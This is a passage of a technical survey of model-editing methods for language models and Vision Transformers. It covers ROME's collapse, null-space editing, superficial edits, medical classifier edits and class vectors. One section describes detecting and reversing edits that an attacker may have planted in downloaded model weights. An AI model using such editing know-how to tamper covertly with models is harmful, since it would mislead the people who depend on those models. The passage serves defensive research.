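The distance between the edited and original weights rose slowly, then jumped when the model collapsed. Gupta and colleagues argue that the edited layer drifts until the layers trained alongside it can no longer use its output. That explains the gradual decline, but in ROME a single edit caused the jump. Making one of these "disabling edits" on an unedited model broke that model too. Such edits moved the weights about 400 times as far as normal ones. The researchers called this a fundamental limitation of ROME.

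### An error in the original code

Two months later, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Rebuilding ROME*, traced the disabling edits to the published code. ROME is supposed to use a key averaged over random prefixes. Write k̄ for this average and k° for the key from the prompt alone. The code used both:

Δ = (v* − W₀k°)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k°).

If the formula uses the same key throughout, the denominator is always positive, and it is small only if the key is small or lies in heavily used directions. Using two different keys can bring the denominator close to zero even when neither condition holds, which makes the update enormous. For example, let C be diagonal with entries 9 and 1, with k̄ = (1, 1) and k° = (0.9, −0.05). The denominator is 10/9 if k̄ is used in both places but 0.05 in the mixed formula, so the update is 22 times as large for the same gap. The mixed formula still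 gives exactly the right output for k°, so the edit counts as a success even though it wrecks the model.

The researchers tested two repairs, one with averaged keys throughout and one with prompt-only keys throughout. These are the results for 5,000 CounterFact facts on GPT-J:

| Version and procedure | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged keys, each edit on a fresh model | 99.7 | 99.1 | 80.6 | 92.2 |
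| Original code, in sequence | 62.4 | 59.1 | 52.1 | 57.5 |
| Averaged keys, in sequence | 97.9 | 96.2 | 59.5 | 80.2 |
| Prompt-only keys, in sequence | 99.9 | 94.1 | 52.6 | 75.6 |

The code, as well as the method, may therefore have contributed to ROME's poor results on long sequences of edits in 2022. Gradual damage continued after the repair. The neighbourhood score was still 21 points lower after 5,000 sequential edits than for separate edits, the weights kept growing, and performance on other language tasks declined.

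*Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing* (2024) reports that consistent averaged keys kept the model stable, but edits often failed on the facts that had previously caused collapse. The bare prompt produces a key very different from the average, so it does not trigger the new value. Putting one of the random prefixes in front of the test prompt raised success on these facts to 100%, but success on paraphrases was only 17% in GPT-2 XL and 33% in GPT-J.

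### Null-space projection

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, a paper published at ICLR 2025, proposed confining every update to directions that ordinary keys do not use. They take keys K₀ from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, form the matrix C₀ = K₀K₀ᵀ and find its eigenvectors. These are directions at right angles to each other, and each one's eigenvalue measures how heavily the keys use it. The eigenvectors with eigenvalues below 0.01 become the columns of a matrix Û, and the projector is

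P = ÛÛᵀ.

Multiplying a key by P keeps only the part that lies in these directions. If their eigenvalues were exactly zero, PK₀ would be zero, so (W + ΔP)K₀ would equal WK₀. An update of the form ΔP, however large, would then leave every stored output unchanged.

The editor can therefore drop the term that protects old outputs and minimise

‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²,

where K₁ and V₁ hold the new keys and values and K_p holds the keys of earlier edits. The second term keeps the update small, and the third protects the earlier edits. With R = V₁ − WK₁, the solution is

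ΔP = RK₁ᵀP(K_pK_pᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹.

For a single fact with no earlier edits, the same algebra as for MEMIT reduces AlphaEdit's update to r(Pk*)ᵀ/(1 + b), where r is the gap v* − Wk* and b = k*ᵀPk*. AlphaEdit therefore replaces the direction C⁻¹k* with Pk*. C⁻¹ shrinks each direction according to how heavily ordinary keys use it, whereas P keeps the little-used directions in full and removes the rest.

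The number b is the squared length of the part of k* that remains after the projection, and the edit moves the output b/(1 + b) of the way to its target. If ordinary keys use almost every direction, b is small and the edit has little effect. At b = 0.1, for example, it moves the output only 9% of the way. Reaching the target exactly would take a weight change of size ‖r‖/√b, which grows without limit as b approaches zero. Protecting earlier edits as well leaves even fewer directions available for the new edit.

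In the two-dimensional example, the eigenvalues of C are 9 and 1, so no direction is unused and P is zero. Raising the cut-off to 2 would count the second axis as unused. The edit would then move the output for (1, 1) from (1, 1) to (1, 2) and leave the output for (3, 0) unchanged, but it would change the output for (0, 1) from (0, 1) to (0, 2), a damage of 1. MEMIT did about the same damage and moved the output for (1, 1) slightly further, to (1, 2.05). On the keys used to compute C, no direction does less total damage than C⁻¹k* for the same change in the output. Any advantage of AlphaEdit must therefore come from its behaviour over many edits or from keys outside the sample.

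Its results over many edits were impressive. Fang and colleagues inserted 2,000 CounterFact facts in batches of 100:

| Model | Method | Efficacy | Paraphrase | Neighbourhood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | AlphaEdit | 98.9 | 94.2 | 67.9 |
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 98.6 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.8 | 96.4 | 75.5 |

The paper reports that adding the projection to existing editors takes one line of code and improves their performance by 36.7% on average. Models edited with the projection kept their general language ability through 3,000 edits, while models edited with other methods had lost most of theirs by 2,000. But Llama-3-8B's neighbourhood score fell from 89.5 before editing to 67.9, so the projection did not protect everything the model knew.

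### How far the protection goes

Liu, Liu and Li (2026), in *BetaEdit*, explain why the protection is incomplete. In practice C₀ usually has no zero eigenvalues, so the true null space contains only the zero vector. The cut-off treats small eigenvalues as zero, so every edit slightly changes old outputs. They measured this change, ‖(W + Δ)K₀ − V₀‖, over 2,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. It grew steadily with AlphaEdit and was often larger than with MEMIT.

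Much of the benefit seems to come instead from the term that protects earlier edits. Liu and colleagues prove that, if successive updates never point in opposing directions, including the earlier keys makes the total weight change smaller. Each new update avoids directions that previous edits used, so fewer of the overlap terms add up. Doubling MEMIT's λ to 30,000, or protecting random keys instead of the edited ones, also slowed the growth but made the edits less successful. Their method, BetaEdit, restores the penalty on old outputs and recomputes the projector about every 1,000 edits, with the edited keys included. They report that it still works after 10,000 edits, when most other editors have almost no success. According to *FedAlphaEdit* (2026), *EvoEdit* and *LOKI* also extend null-space editing to long sequences.

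An independent test by Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, reproduced the original efficacy, paraphrase and neighbourhood scores at 2,000 edits and then carried on. The table shows efficacy on CounterFact, where 50% is no better than chance:

| Model | 2,000 edits | 5,000 edits | 10,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 99.3% | 49.0% | 69.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 97.5% | 48.2% | 47.5% |
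| GPT-2 XL | 99.5% | 49.2% | 48.5% |
| GPT-J | 99.8% | 48.3% | 97.8% |

GPT-J's return to 97.8% is hard to believe, and Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether it is an artefact of the evaluation. Llama-3-8B's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 after 10,000 edits. Generated text was already incoherent after 2,000 edits, and the researchers could not determine whether the edits or the published code caused this.

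AlphaEdit worked well on Qwen2.5-3B but failed on Gemma-2-2B and Phi-3. The formula assumes that an edit contributes linearly to the hidden state, which is not true in Gemma-2 because the model rescales the feed-forward output before adding it. The Phi-3 result is less informative because the unedited model already scored close to chance on the same test.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, looked for the damage in the weights. Keeping only the largest rank-one parts from a singular value decomposition, which made up 5% of the total size, preserved about 63% of Llama-3-8B's performance on language tasks. Random changes of a fixed size did far more harm in these directions than in the smaller ones. Over 2,000 MEMIT edits, the largest directions rotated nearly 90 degrees from where they started, and performance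 collapsed over the same period.

That timing alone doesn't prove that the rotation caused the collapse, but results with the researchers' filter, REVIVE, support a causal link. REVIVE removes from each update anything that touches the largest directions. With it, MEMIT still had 83% success on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama-3-8B. An editor may therefore need to protect the structure of W as well as the outputs for a sample of keys.

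### When the old answer comes back

An override can also fail in the opposite way, when the model returns to the old fact. In *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (ACL 2025), Xie, Cao and colleagues edited Llama-3-8B-Instruct to name Donald Trump as US president. The model did so when asked directly, but it reverted to Joe Biden when the prompt began with a question about whether Biden was the president.

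The researchers call this superficial editing. In one test, all four editing methods had 100% success on the plain prompt. When the researchers put a Wikipedia summary of the old answer before the prompt, the old answer returned in 72.5% of cases after AlphaEdit, 55.0% after ROME, 52.8% after MEMIT and 49.5% after fine-tuning. Because they chose test cases that fit their definition of a superficial edit, these figures are useful for comparing editors but not for estimating how often an ordinary user would see the old answer.

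To find the cause, Xie and colleagues copied hidden states from runs with the misleading prefix into runs without it. In the early layers, the prefix weakened the new answer at the subject's last token, but the old answer did not build up there. The old answer came from particular attention heads in later layers, which carried it to the end of the prompt. Feed-forward edits do not change those heads, which fits the idea that an edit overrides a fact without deleting it.

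Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026), in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, reached a similar conclusion from the edited weights. They trained a single binary mask to undo ROME and MEMIT edits of many facts. It reversed 80% of the edits used in training and more than 70% of others. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%. Different edits therefore depend on a common set of weights. The mask removes excess attention in later layers, which brings back the old facts, so the edits had only suppressed them.

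### Letting the model finish its answer

The usual tests overstate success even without misleading prompts. Many use teacher forcing, which feeds the model each correct token of the answer before asking for the next, so an early mistake cannot spoil the rest. They also stop reading when the output is as long as the correct answer. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, removed these aids one at a time for single edits to Llama-3-8B. FT-M is single-layer fine-tuning, and ROME is the repaired version:

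| How the answer was tested | FT-M | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher forcing | 100% | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| Free generation, cut to the correct length | 100% | 96.7% | 92.9% |
| The same, graded by another language model | 100% | 95.4% | 88.6% |
| The same, without the cut | 20.2% | 47.8% | 46.1% |
| The same, with an instruction before the question | 52.8% | 55.6% | 52.9% |

Most of the loss came from what the model wrote after the right answer. For example, when asked when April Fools' Day ends, one edited model answered April 1st and then added that this ends at noon on April 2nd. Some of the rambling may come from the base model, which would explain why an instruction helped FT-M so much, but nearly half the answers were still wrong even with an instruction. Six editors averaged 38.5% success on real questions that Llama-2-7B-chat had previously got wrong, compared with about 96%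 under the usual tests.

After 1,000 edits made one at a time to three models from 2023 and 2024, average success was about 9%. FT-M did best, at 40.5%, and the repaired ROME scored 0.1% on each model, compared with a combined score of 80.2 after 5,000 edits to GPT-J. Free generation can't fully explain the gap, because ROME scored only 3 to 11% in this evaluation even with teacher forcing. The newer models may be more fragile, and CounterFact's comparison of the probabilities of two answers is a much easier test than producing a correct one.

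### Finding and undoing an edit from the weights

Someone who downloads a model may want to know whether an attacker has edited it. If they have the original weights, they can recover a rank-one update exactly by subtracting those weights from the downloaded ones. Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025) showed in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* that much of the information about an edit can be recovered without the original weights.

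A single added direction can stand out because of its size. The largest singular value of W + Λdᵀ is the maximum of uᵀ(W + Λdᵀ)v over unit vectors u and v. With u along Λ and v along d, the expression equals uᵀWv + ‖Λ‖‖d‖. If ‖Λ‖‖d‖ is much larger than the singular values of W, this choice comes close to the maximum, and the largest rank-one part of the edited matrix is almost the edit itself. In the two-dimensional example, the edit changes the singular values from 1 and 1 to 2.81 and 1.00. The top direction becomes roughly (0.08, 1), close to the edit's direction of (0.11, 1).

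Using C can make an edit easier to detect, because an update along C⁻¹k* usually changes the matrix more than the plain update along k*.

In GPT-2 XL, the cosine similarity between ROME's update and the largest part of the edited matrix was 0.98. Youssef and colleagues restored the model's original answer for 94.5% of edits by deleting the 11 largest parts. The similarity was lower in newer models, at 0.77 in GPT-J and 0.20 in Llama-3-8B, where the edit was spread across several of the largest parts. Deleting up to 15 parts restored about 80% of the original answers in both of these models, but only 63% in Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3-8B did as well on six language tasks after the reversal as before it. Although the largest parts have been found to support general ability, the reversal removes only a few of them from a single matrix.

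The researchers also recovered the new object without using the original wording of the fact. They gave the model a fixed, meaningless input and trained the other weights of the edited layer so that the model would output whatever object the edited matrix contained, using 600 edited matrices as examples. On new edits this worked 99% of the time in GPT-2 XL, 96% in Llama-3-8B and 91% in Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy was at least 87% for kinds of relation that were not in the training set.

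Reversal is harder if a model contains many edits and the user wants to keep some of them. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) points out that a single rank-one component of the matrix can hold information about several facts, so deleting it may also undo the wanted edits. Its method shrinks individual entries of the singular vectors instead of removing whole components.

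## Editing Vision Transformers (2023 to 2026)

Vision Transformers contain the same kind of feed-forward matrices that ROME edits in language models, but an image has no equivalent of the word in a prompt that names the thing to change. Brown and colleagues included Vision Transformers in their robustness tests in 2023. Since 2024, other researchers have designed editors specifically for these networks, but they disagree about which weights to edit.

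### Patches, the class token and the choice of matrix

ViT-B/16, a widely used Vision Transformer, cuts a 224 × 224-pixel image into 196 patches of 16 × 16 pixels. It turns each patch into a vector with 768 entries and adds one more vector, the class token, which starts the same for every image. These 197 vectors, called tokens, pass through twelve blocks, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. After the last block, the output head calculates the category scores from the class token alone.

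Attention in a vision transformer works in both directions, unlike in a GPT model, so every patch can draw on every other patch and on the class token. *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023) divides a single head's attention matrix into regions, according to whether the class token or a patch is at each end, and sets regions to zero to find out which exchanges matter. In ViT-B/16 this matrix has 38,809 entries, of which 38,416 connect patches with patches and only 196 let the class token draw on the patches.

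A rank-one update could go into any of the network's matrices, but Λ is easier to find for some than for others. The second feed-forward matrix, with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, is the closest match to the one ROME edits in GPT, and the same exact formula for Λ applies. The first feed-forward matrix comes before a nonlinear function, so an editor would have to search for Λ, as with convolutional layers.

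Each attention part has query, key, value and output matrices. The output matrix, which combines the results of the heads, also adds directly to the hidden state. The query and key matrices determine how much each token draws on the others. Updating either of these two changes where information goes, so they don't fit the description of a layer as a store of key-value pairs.

The output head is the simplest matrix to edit exactly. Its key is the final class token, and its value is a list of 1,000 category scores. But an edit there changes those scores directly, which is also where supervised fine-tuning introduces its bias towards the labelled category.

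### Which token supplies the key

Patches correspond most naturally to the locations that Santurkar and colleagues marked in VGG16. To edit the response to a snowy road, one could take the keys from the patches that cover the road. The user again needs a mask, and by the middle of the network each patch also contains information from the rest of the picture. The last block's feed-forward output for the patches never reaches the output head, so the edit must be made in an earlier block, where attention can still carry the corrected features to the class token.

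The class token needs no mask and provides exactly one key per image, much as the last subject token provides one key per fact. However, it summarises the whole image, so its key for a van in snow reflects both the van and the snow. An edit based on that key might carry over to other vans, to other snowy scenes, or only to vans in snow.

The choice of token also affects the second-moment matrix C. For the second feed-forward matrix, C is invertible only if the sample contains 3,072 linearly independent keys. Sixteen pictures supply 3,136 patch keys, although so few pictures would give a poor estimate. Each picture has only one class token, so an editor using class tokens needs at least 3,072 pictures. A C computed from class tokens alone also does not limit how much the edit changes the outputs for patches, which pass through the same weights.

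### A benchmark of real mistakes

Rewriting requires the user to know which visual concept causes an error, where it is in the image and what the network should treat it as. *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) dropped these requirements with an editor that takes one misclassified image and its correct label.

To find mistakes, they collected unlabelled photographs from Flickr and ran them through two classifiers: the ViT-B/16 they wanted to edit and a stronger version initialised from CLIP's weights. They kept the photographs on which the two disagreed most, measuring disagreement by how far apart the predicted categories are in WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning. Two of the researchers checked the labels. The final set has 2,354 photographs in 16 groups, each with one kind of confusion. The largest group has 410 photographs of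 jeeps that the network labelled as half-tracks, and the smallest has 49 of umbrellas that it labelled as restaurants.

Two more groups contain generated images. One has 860 images from 22 categories in the style of oil paintings, and the other has 1,092 images from 32 categories showing objects under stage lighting.

The researchers made a separate edit for each image and tested it on all the other images in the same group, so a group of 123 images gives 123 × 122, or 15,006, tests of generalization. The two parts of the benchmark test different things. In a group of photographs, every image has the same correct label and the same wrong prediction, so an edit that simply makes the network more likely to predict "volleyball" can score well. In the two generated groups, an edit made with a painting of a stingray has to help with paintings of bullfrogs and syringes. Only these two groups test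 whether an edit carries over to other categories, which was the hard part of the 2021 experiments.

Yang and colleagues argued that ordinary ImageNet images are too easy a test of locality, because the network classifies most of them with a wide margin. They selected 2,071 borderline images from ImageNet and two related collections of artistic renditions and sketches. Small side effects are more likely to change predictions on these images, so the test is good for ranking editing methods, but its scores exaggerate the damage a user would see on everyday pictures.

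### Learning which weights to change

The researchers first used fine-tuning to narrow down where to edit. They trained three consecutive feed-forward modules at a time, or three consecutive attention modules, to correct the network's predictions on 100 images of volleyballs that it had labelled as basketballs. Editing attention modules harmed locality. Editing feed-forward modules 8 to 10 gave the best balance between generalization and locality, so the researchers edited these by default in the rest of the study.

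These three parts contain about 14 million weights, or 16.5% of the network. To select among them, the researchers trained a second network, a hypernetwork, that takes the image as input and outputs a mask of weights to change. Each entry in the mask includes or excludes all the weights connected to one of the 3,072 inner units of a feed-forward matrix, so six matrices need 18,432 decisions instead of one per weight.

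Training the hypernetwork requires many practice errors. The researchers made them with CutMix, which pastes a piece of one image onto another, usually changing the network's prediction. The practice edit tries to restore the prediction for the untouched image. Each round has three steps:

1. The hypernetwork proposes a mask for the altered image.
2. Gradient descent takes five steps on the selected weights, to bring the prediction for the altered image closer to the one for the original.
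3. The hypernetwork adjusts its proposals so that such edits work better, with a penalty on the number of weights selected.

The pairs of images are exemplars, like the road with and without snow, but training compares the final predictions instead of the features of one layer. Training takes about nine hours on one GPU. To make a real edit, the user supplies a misclassified image with its correct label, and the program fine-tunes the selected weights on that label. A threshold sets how many weights the mask selects.

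Most of the editors corrected nearly 100% of the images used to make the edits. They differed in generalization and locality, which Yang and colleagues plot as curves, so the ranking is clearer than the size of the gaps:

| Method | Weights it changed in ViT-B/16 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Learned mask | selected units in feed-forward parts 8 to 10 | best balance of generalization and locality |
| Fine-tuning | all of feed-forward parts 8 to 10 | more generalization but less locality than with a sparse mask |
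| ROME | second matrix of feed-forward part 12 | transferred poorly |
| LoRA, rank eight | query and value matrices in all blocks | good locality, poor generalization |
| MEND and KE (hypernetworks that produce updates) | feed-forward parts 10 to 12 | poor locality on photographs, poor generalization on generated images |
| T-Patcher | one new unit in feed-forward part 12 | generalization varied greatly between images |

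Random masks did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that favours few changes. They did much worse than learned masks only when the mask selected less than 1.65% of the network's weights, so choosing the right weights matters most when the edit is very sparse. The learned masks overlapped more for images with the same kind of error than for images from different groups, which suggests that the hypernetwork had learned something about particular errors.

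The mask was meant to limit the number of adjustable weights, but it also limits the rank of the edit. At its sparsest setting, it leaves about 154 of the 3,072 inner units adjustable in an average matrix. The change to a second feed-forward matrix then has about 154 nonzero columns, so its rank is at most about 154. Without the mask, the rank could be as high as 768.

### Whether ROME fails on images

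Yang and colleagues conclude that ROME "shows limited promise in generalizing to ViTs" and attribute this to its design for GPT. But the learned mask worked in blocks 8 to 10, which they had chosen by a search that used fine-tuning, while ROME edited only block 12. The methods therefore differed in both update rule and location, and either difference could explain the result.

There are good reasons to suspect the place. No attention follows the last feed-forward part, so an edit there can affect the prediction only through the class token. Write r for v* − W₀k*, the vector that the edit adds to the class token of the edited image. For another image, the edit adds sr, where s is that image's share of the edit, as defined for the generators. If we ignore the final normalisation step, the score of category c changes by

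s(w_cᵀr),

where w_c is the row of the output head for that category. Every image gets the same pattern of score changes, and only the size differs.

Suppose the edit corrects a painting of a stingray by raising its "stingray" score by 4. A painting of a bullfrog with a share of 0.5 then gains 2 points for "stingray" and none for "bullfrog", unless r also raises the "bullfrog" score. A last-block edit can work when all the images in a group need the same new label, but it is unlikely to correct other categories because its target value is optimized for one label. If the edit is in an earlier block, later layers can respond differently to the same added vector depending on the rest of the image.

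Peter Hase and colleagues had found similar evidence in the language model GPT-J, where ROME worked well at every layer they tried except the last. An experiment that edits only the last block of a Vision Transformer therefore tests ROME at the position where it did worst in GPT-J.

ROME may still transfer poorly for other reasons. In GPT it averages the key over 20 random prefixes, but a single photograph gives only one key. The class token's key may also change more between two pictures of volleyballs than a subject's key does between two sentences. To separate these explanations, one could run ROME in every block, with keys from the class token and from patches, and also fine-tune only the second matrix of block 12. If fine-tuning that matrix also worked badly, the location would be the main cause.

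LoRA's results have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues attribute its good locality to its low rank, but LoRA also edited attention matrices instead of feed-forward matrices, and it edited them in all twelve blocks. So its poor generalization is weak evidence against low-rank edits of blocks 8 to 10.

### Attention or feed-forward layers

Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025), in *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, argue that earlier editing methods took their focus on feed-forward layers from work on language models. They found that attention influences a Vision Transformer's predictions more than the feed-forward layers do. Their method identifies the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction and removes the corresponding features. It then learns a projection matrix that adjusts the image representation to keep predictions on unrelated images stable. They report better generalization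 and locality than earlier editing methods for Vision Transformers on several datasets.

This result and the 2024 finding that editing attention harms locality can both be true, because the studies measured different things. Huang and colleagues measured how much attention contributes to predictions, while the 2024 search measured the side effects of retraining its weights. Huang and colleagues' result may help explain the 2024 finding. A component that strongly influences every prediction is risky to fine-tune without restrictions, because any unwanted change there also affects every prediction.

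The kind of intervention matters too. Fine-tuning three attention parts can change how all the tokens exchange information in every image, while removing features from a few heads is much more limited. LoRA also changed attention weights in the 2024 tests but preserved locality well, so the harm probably came from training attention without restrictions, rather than from changing it at all. The 2024 search covered only one kind of mistake, volleyballs labelled as basketballs.

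A head's features can be removed without changing the network's parameters. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) does this by manipulating the attention weights of individual heads in CLIP's image encoder each time the network runs. Setting a head's columns in the attention output matrix to zero would make the removal permanent. In ViT-B/16, each of the twelve heads in a block supplies 64 of that matrix's 768 inputs, so the change has rank at most 64.

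A projection can be closer to a rank-one edit. Removing a single direction u of length one from the final features multiplies them by I − uuᵀ. If the output head W follows directly, the combined matrix is

W(I − uuᵀ) = W − (Wu)uᵀ,

which is a rank-one update of the head. Removing several directions gives an update of the corresponding rank. This kind of edit subtracts a feature's effect on all the categories at once, so it has no built-in preference for one label.

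Finding the responsible heads remains difficult. *Pruning as a Lens* (2026), a study of the Vision Transformer DINOv2, treats the role of each head and the number of heads a network needs as open questions. As with causal tracing in language models, knowing that a component influences a prediction doesn't show that it is the best one to edit. A direct test would compare rank-one updates to the attention output matrix and the second feed-forward matrix of the same block, using the same images. Both matrices add to the hidden state in the same way, so any difference in locality would come from their inputs and their place in the block.

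### Null-space edits of medical classifiers

*X-Edit* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) returned to editing the feed-forward layers with a closed-form update. It corrects errors in medical image classifiers, where a hospital may want to fix newly discovered mistakes without making the classifier worse at diagnoses it already gets right.

X-Edit chooses layers by causal tracing. It adds random noise to the patch tokens of a misclassified image, restores the clean feed-forward activation at one layer, and measures how much the probability of the correct label recovers. It averages the recovery over 32 noisy runs and selects the three layers where it is largest. Because the noise affects every patch, the user doesn't have to mark anything in the image.

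However, tracing an error is harder than tracing a known fact. Meng and colleagues traced facts that the model completed correctly, so restoring activations from the clean run could recover the correct answer. Here the clean run gives the wrong answer, and the probability of the correct label may be low with or without noise. Tracing selects the layers that provide the existing evidence for the correct label, but the mistake may arise in other layers. Liu and colleagues varied the number of edited layers but did not compare the traced layers with randomly chosen ones.

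The update uses AlphaEdit's null-space formula with image features. The protected keys come from the class tokens of 500 correctly classified training images, called anchors. The new keys are the class tokens of the misclassified images, and a few steps of gradient descent find the target values.

The first factor in the formula is the matrix R, which holds the gaps between these targets and the current outputs. R has one column for each image, so the rank of the change is at most the number of images edited together. A single image gives a rank-one update in each of the three layers. In the largest experiment, with 93 errors, the rank in each layer was at most 93.

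The keys of X-Edit's 500 anchors have an exact null space because they span at most 500 directions. In a network the size of ViT-B/16, the inputs to a feed-forward block have 768 entries, and the inputs to its second matrix have 3,072. AlphaEdit computed its projector from 100,000 facts and had to treat small eigenvalues as zero. X-Edit can leave the layer's outputs for its anchors almost exactly unchanged, but it protects far fewer examples than AlphaEdit.

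This protects only the class tokens of the anchors in one layer, although Liu and colleagues describe it as a mathematical guarantee that edits don't disturb established diagnoses. The patches of the same images pass through the edited matrix without protection. If the layer comes before the last block, attention can carry the altered patch features into the class token. Images from other patients are also unprotected unless their keys resemble those of the anchors.

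The researchers tested X-Edit on blood cells, skin lesions, abdominal organs and retinas from the MedMNIST collection, and on two tasks that involve staging liver fibrosis. They took the errors from a validation set and measured accuracy on separate test images. The table shows the number of errors fixed, followed by the change in test accuracy in percentage points:

| Test | Errors to fix | Fine-tuning | Learned mask | X-Edit | Retraining on all data |
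|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood cells | 14 | 14, −0.94 | 12, −3.27 | 14, −0.36 | 14, −0.29 |
| Skin lesions | 93 | 93, −4.04 | 77, −28.38 | 92, −1.00 | 93, −0.30 |
| Organs | 3 | 3, −0.03 | 3, +0.06 | 3, +0.23 | 3, +0.03 |
| Retinas | 38 | 38, −3.50 | 27, −9.25 | 38, −0.50 | 38, +1.50 |
| Liver, stage 4 or earlier | 11 | 11, −29.79 | 6, −33.33 | 11, −5.68 | 10, −11.35 |
| Liver, stage 1 or later | 8 | 8, −56.74 | 1, 0.00 | 8, −4.25 | 4, −1.42 |

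X-Edit fixed nearly every error and did less damage than fine-tuning in all six tests. Elastic weight consolidation, which discourages changes to weights that mattered for the original task, did about as much damage as ordinary fine-tuning. An X-Edit correction took 0.18 to 1.31 seconds per image, which was faster than the learned mask in every test but slower than fine-tuning for the skin lesions, the retinas and one liver task.

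The worst fine-tuning result probably reflects the bias towards the training labels. Fine-tuning lost 56.74 points on the second liver task, which left the network below 44% accuracy. That is worse than guessing, because the task has only two categories. This would happen if the network started giving most images the label that was correct for the eight errors.

Fine-tuning was also at a disadvantage because it trained only on the errors, while X-Edit had statistics from 500 correctly classified images. Adding those images to the fine-tuning data would have been fairer and might have prevented much of the collapse. Still, X-Edit has a practical advantage, because a hospital can compute K₀K₀ᵀ in advance (K₀ holds the anchors' keys) and make later edits without access to the original patients' images.

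The learned mask's poor results don't necessarily contradict the 2024 benchmark. The mask was limited to correcting one image at a time, with groups of errors left for future work, while these tests involved up to 93 errors.

The liver tests have only 141 test images, so X-Edit's losses there amount to eight images on one test and six on the other. Retraining on all the data, which was meant as an upper bound, did worse than X-Edit on one of these tasks, which also suggests that the results are noisy.

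The experiments also leave generalization largely untested, because the count of fixed errors covers only the images used to make the edits. If the corrections carried over to similar mistakes, accuracy on the test images should rise, but it rose only for the organ images, where about 41 more of 17,778 were classified correctly. In further tests on tissue images, editing more layers or taking more optimisation steps fixed more errors but did more damage, and adding anchors reduced the damage.

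### Moving a whole category

*Exploring and Leveraging Class Vectors for Classifier Editing* works with averages over a category instead of individual images. A Class Vector is a category's average final feature vector after fine-tuning minus its average before fine-tuning. If the average for "airport" moves from (1, 1) to (1, 4), the Class Vector is (0, 3). Adding −1.5 times this vector to an airport's features would move (1, 4) to (1, −0.5), past the starting point, so that the classifier no longer recognises airports.

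The method can apply the shift in two ways. The first leaves the weights unchanged and adds the shift to an image's features as it runs through the network, if those features are similar enough to the category's average (a cosine similarity above 0.5 by default). The second changes the weights by training a small part of the last block until the features of a few reference images reach the shifted position.

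Adding a shift to the features resembles a rank-one edit, since both add a multiple of a fixed vector to a layer's output. A rank-one edit adds Λ(dᵀk), which varies in proportion to the overlap between the input k and the direction d. The Class Vector method instead adds either the whole shift or nothing, so it has no side effects on images below the threshold.

In one test, the researchers made ViT-B/16 classifiers forget a category. The Class Vector method, which shifts the features, reduced accuracy on the forgotten category to zero for handwritten digits, satellite images and traffic signs, and left accuracy on the other categories between 98.6 and 99.7%. Training the network to get the category wrong also removed it, but accuracy on the other categories fell below 44%. On images of 45 kinds of aerial scene, however, Class Vector reduced accuracy on the forgotten category only to 28.2%.

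The researchers attribute this selectivity to neural collapse, a pattern in which the final features of each category gather tightly around their average and the averages spread out evenly. With k categories, the cosine similarity between two averages, measured from their common centre, should be −1/(k − 1). For ten digits that is −0.11, and the researchers measured −0.10.

Neural collapse also means that C may add little when editing a whole category in the last layer. If the categories are equally common and their averages spread out this evenly, then summing uuᵀ over the centred averages u gives a multiple of the identity matrix within the space they span. With C computed from such centred features, C⁻¹k* points in the same direction as k*, so the rewriting update is the same as the plain one. This reasoning doesn't apply to snow, which isn't a category, or to features deeper inside the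 network.

The researchers also repeated the 2021 tests with snowy vehicles and written "iPod" labels on three CLIP Vision Transformers. For snow, they subtracted the difference between the Class Vectors for snowy and ordinary pictures of an object. Their closest competitor, DirMatch, is based on the work of Santurkar and colleagues and trains the network to match features for each image separately. Average accuracy, in percent, was:

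| Method | Snow, B/16 | Snow, B/32 | Snow, L/14 | Labels, B/16 | Labels, B/32 | Labels, L/14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 55.2 | 53.4 | 60.2 | 48.9 | 76.7 | 38.9 |
| Retraining with category labels | 55.8 | 55.8 | 75.3 | 80.0 | 66.7 | 98.8 |
| DirMatch | 72.0 | 73.9 | 74.6 | 97.7 | 91.1 | 87.8 |
| Class Vector, shifted features | 69.7 | 72.2 | 71.3 | 88.9 | 98.9 | 93.3 |
| Class Vector, edited weights | 72.7 | 76.2 | 78.3 | 98.9 | 99.0 | 93.3 |

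Both Class Vector edits improved greatly on the unedited networks. In the snow test, shifting the features did slightly worse than DirMatch on all three networks, and editing the weights did slightly better. The edit used five of the 20 pictures in each of the seven categories, leaving 105 for testing, so the weight edit's advantage was about one, two and four pictures on the three networks. The test is also easier than the original because every test category supplied its own reference pictures, whereas in the original a single police van had to supply a correction for other vehicles. In the label test, many pictures are rotated, cropped or recoloured copies of a few photographs, so the reference and test pictures can be very similar.

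Retraining with category labels barely helped the two smaller networks in snow. For ViT-B/16, the standard deviation of accuracy across categories was 48 points, close to the maximum possible with an average of 55.8%. The network must therefore have classified almost everything correctly in some categories and almost nothing in others, which would be expected if retraining had biased it towards certain labels. Retraining matched the Class Vector methods when more than about 35% of the target images were available for training.

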